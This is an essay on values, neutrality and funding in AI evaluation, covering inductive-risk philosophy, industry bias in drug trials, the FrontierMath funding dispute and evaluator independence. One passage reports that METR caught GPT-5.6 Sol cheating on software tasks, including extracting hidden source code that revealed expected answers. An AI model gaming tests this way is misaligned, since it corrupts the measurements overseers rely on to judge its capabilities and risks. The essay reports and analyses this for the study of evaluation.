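Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He said that a scientist who determines that a probability is 31% accepts the hypothesis that it is 31%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypothesis, including that one. This seems right as an account of belief, since someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without first reaching a conclusion about her own confidence. But an evaluator has to publish a number, and since she could always check it further, she has to decide when to stop. Douglas argues that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement into the estimate, where it is harder to see and discuss.

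Jeffrey admitted that his view had "great difficulties", including the need for a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers a probability on a hypothesis. This is a serious difficulty for AI evaluation, because the 31% depends on the assumption that one model in ten is dangerous, and nobody has a reliable count. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, a flagged model has about a 4% chance of being dangerous, and if thirty in a hundred are, the chance is 63%.

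An evaluator can come close to reporting only the evidence by publishing just a test's two error rates. If the test flags dangerous models four times as often as safe ones, each reader can multiply their own starting odds that a model is dangerous by four when the test flags it. But to measure the error rates, somebody had to collect a set of dangerous models and a set of safe ones, and therefore had to decide what "dangerous" means.

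Later philosophers have moved the dispute from what scientists believe to what they tell people. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), concedes that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but revives his conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. She thinks they must make value judgements for deep practical reasons. Stephen John, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), also takes the argument to be about scientists' duties when they communicate, but denies that it applies when they address the public. His view is attractive because a private adviser may know that her client is the doctor, whereas both the doctor and the vet will read a public report.

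Isaac Levi (1960) defended science differently in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, arguing that scientists can accept hypotheses, but only for the ends of inquiry, such as finding the truth. On this view, someone can accept that a model is safe, as the best answer to a scientific question, and still refuse to release it, because releasing it has practical consequences that believing it safe doesn't. This works well for a researcher whose result nobody will use for years, but less well for an evaluator, because publishing a verdict of "safe" is an action that may lead a company to release the model.

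### Starting the sentence with "if"

Betz agrees with Jeffrey that scientists don't have to assert plain hypotheses, but he doesn't think they have to produce probabilities either. They can say that an outcome is possible, or that they haven't been able to rule it out. They can also state each plausible assumption and report the results that follow from it. For the rat livers, this could mean reporting how much cancer each group of pathologists found.

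His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors should say only that a process is poorly understood. At higher levels, they may give the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, but they should give a full probability distribution only at the highest level. Beam's developers could likewise have written that their small study didn't settle whether the model gives novices material help.

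Douglas replies that even a statement of uncertainty may be inaccurate, and that deciding it is accurate enough is always a moral judgement. Betz objects that her argument works only if every hedged statement carries a substantial risk of error, and that this is plainly false. A scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which policymakers rightly take for granted. If Douglas insists that accepting even such a certain claim involves a moral judgement about error, then so does accepting that Africa is larger than Australia, and we would no longer learn anything special about risky science from her argument.

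Betz has the stronger argument here, but a claim weak enough to be certain may also be too weak to use. "It is possible that this model could help a terrorist" is true of many models. An evaluator has to decide when to stop hedging, and that depends partly on what her readers need to know and what will happen to them if she is wrong. Betz takes seriously a related worry, that policymakers may ignore advice with too many qualifications, although he says the critics who raise it don't offer detailed evidence.

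The same method works on mixed claims, which are empirical claims that contain a word like "safe". In *Values in science*, Uwe Peters (2020) follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel in suggesting that researchers put the definition into the sentence. For example, a researcher would say that *if* "safer" means refusing more of the 46 dangerous requests in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, then a training method made a model safer. Someone who rejects this definition of safety can still accept the sentence. The wording also stops researchers from imposing their own definition on the public while seeming to report a plain fact.

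Alexandrova, who introduced the idea of mixed claims, had already considered this proposal and rejected it. In Peters's account, she objects that it only moves the values into the choice of definition, which somebody still has to make. Scientists can't borrow the public's definition, because members of the public disagree, and they can't study every definition, because there are too many. Peters replies that they could use the majority's definition, report how many people hold each view, or pick a definition just because nobody has studied it yet. These replies give an evaluator little help. Following the majority is one contestable way of deciding whose view counts. There are a great many definitions of safety that nobody has studied, most of them for good reason, and the evaluator may have the money to test only two.

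Alexandrova also thinks that a rule confining scientists to the facts wastes some of what they learn. Psychologists who study orphans in institutions, for example, learn something about what is good for children. Peters answers that the people who choose the definitions, such as philosophers or elected officials, ought to consult the scientists, which is a good answer as long as they actually do.

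As Peters argues, a researcher can assert a result without endorsing the values in its definition, but she still needs values to choose which definitions to study, as Alexandrova says. Peters can accept Alexandrova's point because he counts the choice of definition as setting the agenda, which the value-free ideal has always allowed. He also argues that this choice need not count as part of science, though he admits that deciding where science begins is partly a value judgement.

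Dung's objections are more practical. He leaves open whether conditional reporting could work in principle, but he thinks researchers would have to do more than name a measure, such as user ratings. They would also have to identify the assumption behind it as an ethical one, present their main results as depending on it, and mention that reasonable people might assume something else. Doing this for every value assumption could produce more conditionals than anyone can handle. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of a single finding, and Dung points out that choosing which versions to report also takes value judgements. He still recommends conditionals for a few assumptions that are both important and hard to settle.

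### Three numbers for one model

A recent evaluation comes close to what Betz and Peters want. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures AI agents by their "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running.

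In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

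Reporting all three figures is much more useful than reporting one. Someone who saw only the 11.3 hours would conclude that the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a comparison that Transformer makes. The other two figures show how much that ranking depends on one decision about scoring. A manager who wants working software should probably count cheating as failure, since a program that cheats on its tests is no use to her. A researcher who wants to know how well the model does when it isn't cheating might prefer to discard those attempts, but the resulting interval is too wide to answer her question. Both outlets put the qualification in their headlines, though two technology publications are weak evidence of how ministers read reports.

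METR also meets most of Dung's standard. It stated the assumption and the alternatives in its summary, but presented the treatment of cheating as a matter of method rather than a value judgement.

Other choices also affect the figures but aren't stated as conditions. All three estimates depend on which cheating METR detected, because an unnoticed cheat counts as a success in each. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and someone has to judge whether each doubtful attempt fits this definition. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have given different estimates. The 50% success rate used to define the time horizon is also a choice, and someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the tasks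 it completes 99 times in 100.

METR was open about several of these choices. But unlike with the treatment of cheating, readers can't tell how much difference they made, because METR didn't publish an estimate for each alternative. It could hardly have done so for every choice without creating the web that Dung describes.

METR then said it didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because it didn't trust the three estimates, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Rudner's argument applies here. METR gave no probability that it was wrong and no threshold at which it would have warned of a danger. Perhaps it was so confident that no sensible view of how bad each kind of error would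 be could have changed its answer. But someone who thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm should worry at a probability of just 1%, and she can't tell from METR's conclusion whether the probability was above or below that.

Even a carefully worded report can leave out findings that the evaluator isn't free to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

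### What is impossible, and what isn't

Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who study science and values that the value-free ideal is untenable, though he says the consensus is far from complete. The arguments against the ideal show that nobody can remove every value judgement from an evaluation. Someone has to choose the question and the definitions, decide which alternatives to report, and decide when to stop checking. The ideal allows values in the choice of a question, but the decision to stop checking comes later, during the work that the ideal is supposed to keep free of values. Douglas is right that evaluators who can foresee the harm from an error should consider it when deciding whether to stop.

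They don't show that the final statement of the evidence has to contain a value judgement. A person can agree that GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, without having an opinion about whether it should. Evaluators can often write their results this way if they have the time and data and are willing to say less than their readers would like.

A regulator who has to allow or forbid a release can't leave her conclusion conditional. She needs a threshold, and to set one she must decide how much more weight to give to missing a dangerous model than to raising a false alarm about a safe one. She can choose that weight herself and publish it. If she instead asks the evaluator for a simple yes or no, the evaluator will have to choose it for her.

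## Do funders' interests change what evaluators find?

An evaluator has to decide how much doubt to accept, and she may decide differently if one answer suits whoever is paying her. The best evidence comes from medicine, where thousands of trials test products in similar ways and most reports say who paid. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s. A typical study compares the results of industry-funded trials of a class of drug with those of other trials of the same class.

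### What happens when a company tests its own drug

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. On harmful side effects, the review could pool only four papers, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

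Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others at assigning patients at random, following them up and reporting their planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry bias exists and that the standard lists of faults used to check trials miss it.

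In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. Her claim is stronger than the review's own ratings, which are moderate quality for the evidence on results and low quality for the evidence on conclusions.

A smaller study better shows how a sponsor can win without cheating. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. They took the abstracts of 30 trials funded by drug companies, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed every time, and 27 of the 30 abstracts favoured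 the sponsor's drug.

Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. A company could win most of its trials because it only pays for trials of good drugs, but that can't explain these reversals. Two opposing trials could both be accurate if one focused on symptoms and the other on side effects, but somebody still chose the focus, and the choice kept favouring the sponsor.

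Heres and colleagues went through the full reports looking for choices that might have helped:

- **Dose.** Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that 4 to 8 mg a day of risperidone was best, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working any better. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. Its competitors consistently gave patients more, in some trials up to 12 mg.
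- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when newer drugs came up against it. Few reports said whether the trial had left out patients whom risperidone had already failed to help, and including them would make it look worse.
- **Thresholds.** Some trials aimed to show only that a drug was no worse than its rival. In two of them, a drug could pass with just over 60% of the rival's effect.
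- **Reporting.** Several reports described favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Some companies presented the same trial at several conferences with different first authors, which can make one trial look like several.

None of this requires anyone to invent data, but it isn't proof either. The two authors who looked for these choices knew who had paid for each trial, and the paper says that only repeating a trial without the suspect choice could show whether it had changed the result. Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems were subtle and didn't accuse the companies of trying to mislead. They also found weaknesses in the trials without company money. Independent trials are often too small to detect a difference, and the nine in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients in each group.

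More recent figures are similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were no less common when the full protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, was available. The rate was 89.7% with a protocol available and 84.0% without one, a difference that chance could explain. Heavily cited trials aren't typical, though, and doctors may cite a trial more often because it found that a treatment works.

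### Reading the same evidence differently

A funder's interests can also matter when finished research is summarised. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, studied 106 reviews of research on passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that it wasn't harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. Two trained assessors who didn't know who had written the articles scored their quality. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88.4 times as high when an author had industry ties. The confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the lower end is large.

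The gap is far larger than the one in drug trials. One likely reason is that review authors have more freedom than people running trials, since they decide which studies to trust and how to summarise them. The tobacco industry also had more at stake, because evidence that smoke harms bystanders threatened its main product, while a drug company can survive one disappointing drug.

None of these studies assigned funders at random, so none can show on its own that funding caused the difference. Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, and they can afford larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, instead of changing anyone's mind. That would matter much more for judging the scientists' honesty than for reading their articles, because the published literature is skewed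 either way. The correlations also can't be used to determine whether a particular trial is wrong.

The numbers don't transfer to AI. Researchers can pool drug trials because many address the same question in a similar form, whereas two evaluations of "reasoning" or "bias" may use different tasks, harnesses and scoring. But the choices that Heres and colleagues describe have close counterparts in AI evaluation. The choice of harness can work like the choice of dose. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features than with the Standard harness, so a company could win using only true numbers if it gave such help to its own model and none to a competitor's. A small sample, like the one in the study of Beam, can work like a generous threshold, because it makes it easier to find no clear difference.

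### Who paid for FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about funding in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that models couldn't have seen them in training, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, that scored just over 25%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch didn't tell the public until the day o3 was unveiled.

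Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms on which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

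The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them never found out. After a contractor complained online, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

A company can keep a promise not to train on a benchmark's problems and still gain an advantage from them. Suppose it builds ten versions of a model, tests each on the benchmark, and releases the one with the highest score. It hasn't trained on any of the problems, but the score is partly a result of the selection. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all, but outsiders had no way to check.

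The holdout set provides a partial check. If a company has gained from seeing the solutions, its model should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions it has than on the 50 whose solutions it lacks. But 50 problems is a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, chance alone will often produce a gap of several points. Using the usual formula for the difference between two proportions, the standard error is

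√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

The gap would therefore have to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A holdout set of this size could expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but would probably miss an advantage of five points.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access raised o3's score. *Request for Proposals*, a call for new evaluations from the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, cites the 25% score but cautions that o3 used much more computing power while answering and that OpenAI ran the test itself. The extra computing power could explain some of the improvement without any misuse of the data.

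The secrecy did damage even if the score was sound. Mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI lost the chance to decide. OpenAI could test its models on the problems whenever it liked, while its competitors couldn't, and people who saw the o3 demonstration had no time to ask about this before the press reported the score. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He might have doubted the result anyway, but the arrangement made it much harder for Epoch to answer him.

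Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It also says that, when choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. That condition is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which arose from OpenAI's access to the data and the failure to disclose who was paying. OpenAI's contract already left Epoch free to publish its evaluations.

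### Epoch's accounts today

Epoch AI now publishes a list of its donations of $70,000 or more. Adding them up by donor, as of October 2026, gives these totals:

| Donor | Listed donations |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
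| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Amount not given |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 96% of the $50.1 million. One grant in October 2026, for $22.7 million, makes up 45% of that sum. Epoch also earns money from contracts but doesn't publish their value, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income must be lower than 96%.

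Epoch does paid work for several of the companies whose models it compares. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, in 2026, for an audit of its data. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic commissioned a small pilot for a new benchmark. Epoch has also worked for the British government, the EU's AI Office, and investment firms including Bridgewater. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. Its several competing customers give it some protection, because a company that suspected Epoch of favouring a competitor would have reason to complain.

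Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that these investments will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a good hedge, but an Epoch report that AI progress had stalled could, in principle, lower the value of its own investments. The conflict may be trivial, but readers can't tell because Epoch doesn't say how much it has invested.

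Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, a question on which its staff disagree. An organization can be neutral in the sense of taking no position on policy while getting nearly all its donations from a single source. Epoch also says that many of its projects may help advance AI, and that it chooses them because they improve public understanding.

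### Refusing money but accepting access

METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, keeps a greater distance from developers' money. Its donation page says METR can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says it is funded by donations, including from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and from foundations. It got its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) said the money would pay for ways to test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents.

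That rule appears stricter than an earlier one. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this as one of METR's conflicting incentives. She also said that fundraising limited whom METR could hire, because AI companies were offering such high pay.

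METR does accept access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for model use) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Barnes says that several companies provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating a particular model. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding helps keep its research accurate, which is plausible where payment is concerned. But donations can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released and doesn't want to share. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI wasn't paying METR for its conclusions.

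Other groups work closely with the industry. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers market rates where practical, so that charitable donations don't subsidise private companies. It says it has strict independence safeguards, and it publishes its tax filings. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI systems, says on its fundraising page that developers have used its systems to help align models such as Anthropic's Claude 4, and that governments have used them too. A company can therefore improve a model with the same tool that an outsider could use to judge it.

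Charging developers and refusing their money both have drawbacks. A group that charges may come to depend on the next contract, while one that works for free uses its donors' money to provide a service to rich companies. Those donors can also have ties to the industry. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, got its early funding from Open Philanthropy, which had also given money to OpenAI.

### Donors and governments have interests too

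A foundation that sells nothing can still care which questions evaluators study. In a call for evaluations that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks "directly relevant" to global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of enormous harm, such as threats to billions of lives. It wanted tests of whether AI agents could carry out AI research, master unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermine human oversight or conduct cyberattacks. It offered to consider other abilities if applicants could show how they might lead to a catastrophe. A test of whether a model treats job applicants fairly would have had little chance of funding under that part of the programme.

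The call is for tests on which high scores mean high ability in the real world and low scores mean low ability. Evaluators should document their methods, but the call doesn't specify what they should find. Even so, one donor's priorities can influence what governments know about AI models. Money from an earlier call paid for several benchmarks that evaluators used to test leading models before release. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

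A donor worried about catastrophe may tempt evaluators in the opposite direction from a developer. A developer wants to hear that its model is safe, whereas an evaluator whose grants depend on concern about catastrophe may find it easier to raise more money after an alarming result. This suggests that money from outside the industry can also bias results, but it is an argument about incentives, and there is no study of it comparable to those on drug trials.

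The concern grows if one donor supports much of the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned blog post, estimates that Coefficient Giving provides 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety. The estimate deserves little confidence because the post gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. Epoch's own list is better evidence of dependence, though it covers only one organisation.

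The post also describes personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The post reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. These ties don't show that Epoch has favored Anthropic's models, but readers have the same reason to want to know about them as about similar ties between a drug company and a medical foundation.

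Governments can have a commercial interest as well as a public one. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance and security. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, and the commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American dominance.

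A critic can fairly say that the comparison suited the government that paid for it. One of CAISI's tests measured how often models repeated misleading narratives from the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese evaluator might have tested for misleading American narratives. CAISI's defenders can answer that buyers have good reason to care about a model's security and propaganda, whichever government tests for them. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so outsiders can run the public benchmarks themselves. This defends the measurements well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about which questions CAISI asked or how the commerce secretary used the results.

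### Do evaluators need developers too much to criticise them?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, who compete with evaluators for the same donors, argue that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute aren't independent at all, because AI companies decide whether the groups get access, when they get it and what they must keep confidential. The evaluators call the companies "partners" and treat working with them as a mark of success. Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies, and METR's head used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. On this account, evaluators don't need to be told to go easy on a company, because they know it may not let them test its next model if they anger it.

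The campaigners also think evaluation puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, but an AI company can usually release a model unless somebody shows it is dangerous. Evaluators do that work on the public's behalf, with public or donor money. The campaigners conclude that evaluations help AI companies' reputations and draw effort away from laws that would restrain those companies.

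Defenders of the evaluators reply that laws can more easily require independent evaluation if people already know how to do it. The EU, New York and California have passed laws on AI since this work began. Drug regulation also developed in stages, and the US government didn't require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The defenders accept that staff move between companies and evaluators, but point out that financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, because expertise is scarce. They would rather critics identified bad decisions than suspicious personal ties.

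The two sides disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Having worked for the same companies makes evaluators and developers more likely to share assumptions, which can affect a report without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that anyone softened a report. The reply about expertise explains why evaluators hire from AI companies, but it doesn't show that the practice is harmless.

The argument about access is harder to answer. According to the campaigners, insiders have told them that they can't criticise companies publicly without risking their own access. The insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim, but people who feared losing access would have good reason to stay anonymous. METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated counts against the most extreme version of the charge, since a company would be unlikely to want that publicised. But outsiders see only the criticisms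 that evaluators publish, so they can't tell how many others a company blocked or an evaluator decided not to write.

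## Is neutrality worth pursuing if it cannot be fully reached?

An evaluator who needs companies' permission to test their models, and who has to choose her own definitions, can't be neutral in every sense, but that doesn't settle whether she should try to be. In *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel separates whether neutrality is achievable from whether it is desirable and whether pursuing it does harm. An aim can be worth pursuing even if it can't be fully reached. Editors, for example, are right to correct proofs even though no newspaper gets through a year without a misprint. But some unattainable aims hurt the people who pursue them, as when someone starves himself to reach an impossible weight.

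### The case for keeping the ideal

Van Bouwel responds to van den Berg and Jeong (2022), who defend value neutrality in *Cutting Off the Branch on Which We Are Sitting*. They pose a "bias paradox" by asking on what basis someone who denies that knowledge can be value-neutral can claim that her own knowledge is valid. For example, if a critic says that a benchmark is biased because of who wrote it, its authors can say the same about her criticism.

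According to Van Bouwel, Van den Berg and Jeong defend neutrality in two steps. First, they argue that many critics who seem to reject neutrality actually rely on it. Feminists who exposed male bias in the sciences, for example, were complaining that the research should have been impartial and wasn't. Second, critics who do reject neutrality need another way to tell better knowledge from worse. Some say that socially subordinate groups know more. A servant, for instance, has to understand both his master's world and his own, while the master needs to understand only his own. Van den Berg and Jeong find this and similar claims untenable, so they return to neutrality.

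Van Bouwel thinks they have overlooked a third option. Research can be partial in the sense of incomplete, and the remedy is to add other partial research and have the groups of researchers criticise each other. He takes his example from Helen Longino's work on the study of aggression. Geneticists and researchers who study social environments define aggression differently and ask different questions about it, and neither group's work is a failed attempt at a complete, impartial account.

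This is a good answer to complaints about omissions. If a benchmark mentions far more men than women, someone can add questions about women without claiming that the result is neutral. It is a weaker answer to complaints about errors. If an evaluator records a refusal as an acceptance because she dislikes the company, the record is wrong, and a second perspective doesn't make it partly true. Mutual criticism improves research only if a good objection counts no matter who makes it, and Longino's own rules for criticism include public standards. Van den Berg and Jeong are right that critics need a standard that doesn't change with their politics, but that is a much weaker requirement than keeping research free of values.

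### Can the ideal do harm?

Van Bouwel goes further and argues that promoting the ideal is harmful. One of his reasons is that researchers who think they should have no values won't examine the ones they have. They may also miss trade-offs between scientific virtues, since one theory can be more accurate and another broader.

He also says that established researchers can use the ideal of neutrality against their critics. Marxist, feminist and Austrian economists are open about their values, so mainstream economists can dismiss them as unscientific without answering their criticisms. Something similar could happen in AI evaluation. A benchmark with an openly Christian scoring rubric looks less scientific than one whose rubric mentions no values, even though the people who wrote each rubric had to decide what a good answer was.

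Van Bouwel's last worry is that people who expect science to be neutral will lose trust when they see scientists making choices. In 2020, the public heard conflicting advice about face masks and very different forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, partly because some models counted only short-term deaths while others included the effects of isolation and missed treatment. Van Bouwel suggests that an outdated picture of science made the disappointment worse. He acknowledges that poor communication and journalism may also have contributed, and his examples can't show how much of the distrust came from expecting neutrality.

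Most of these harms come from claiming to be neutral, not from trying to be. An economist who scrutinises a Marxist's assumptions but not his own applies a double standard, and trying harder to be even-handed would help him. Van Bouwel could reply that if funders and journals reward neutrality, they will mostly get claims of neutrality, because claiming it is much easier than working towards it. This seems a good reason to ask evaluators what they did to avoid bias rather than whether they are neutral.

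Giving up the ideal of neutrality also has risks. Hudson (2022), in *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott*, argues that bias gets worse if scientists let non-epistemic values into their assessment of the evidence. Both sides understand bias as something that leads people away from the truth, though Douglas and Elliott say Hudson misrepresented their views.

### Closer to neutral, by which measure?

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". If he is right, some people can be less biased than others even though nobody is completely neutral. An evaluator who wrongly favours one company in two borderline cases out of a thousand is more neutral than one who does so in two hundred, and her results are more useful.

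However, moving closer to neutrality by one measure can mean moving further from it by another. Suppose a model writes a partisan speech for anyone who asks. It gets 100 requests from liberals and 100 from conservatives and writes 200 speeches. Its developer then trains it to refuse such requests, but the training works only on the conservative ones. The model now writes half as many partisan speeches, but all of them are for liberals.

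Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn about such one-sided refusals in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They start from Raz's remark and look for ways to approximate neutrality in language models. Political bias is a good test of the ideal because the evaluator measures neutrality while people demand that she be neutral herself.

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible for several reasons. Neutrality itself promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are political positions too, and saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody can verify that an answer is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles include biases in the training data and in the people who rate answers. A model's answers are also partly random, so even a model that is neutral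 on average will sometimes lean to one side.

These reasons aren't equally strong. Randomness rules out perfect balance in every answer, but a model can still be balanced overall, just as a fair coin is still fair when it lands on heads. Hidden intentions may stop us from knowing whether a model is neutral, but that doesn't make neutrality impossible. The argument about tolerance is harder to answer, though Fisher and colleagues mention a possible reply. Even if neutrality rests on tolerance, it may still be possible to justify political principles without assuming that one way of life is best.

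### Eight approximations and what they cost

They propose eight approximations. Some apply to a single answer, others to a whole system or to all the systems in use.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer. | It frustrates users and may withhold important facts, such as a minority's legal rights. |
| Output | Avoidance | The model offers related information instead of an answer. | It can confuse users, and a fact such as the current school budget can look like an endorsement. |
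| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views. | Someone has to define "reasonable", answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones. |
| Output | Output transparency | The model labels its biased answer as biased. | The biased answer can still do harm. |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike. | It can't tailor answers to users, and individual answers can still be biased. |
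| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's bias. | It may reinforce what users already believe. |
| System | System transparency | The developer explains the model's biases. | Users may be influenced even when they know about the bias. |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different biases. | Users get contradictory answers, some systems may spread misinformation, and some groups can't afford to take part. |

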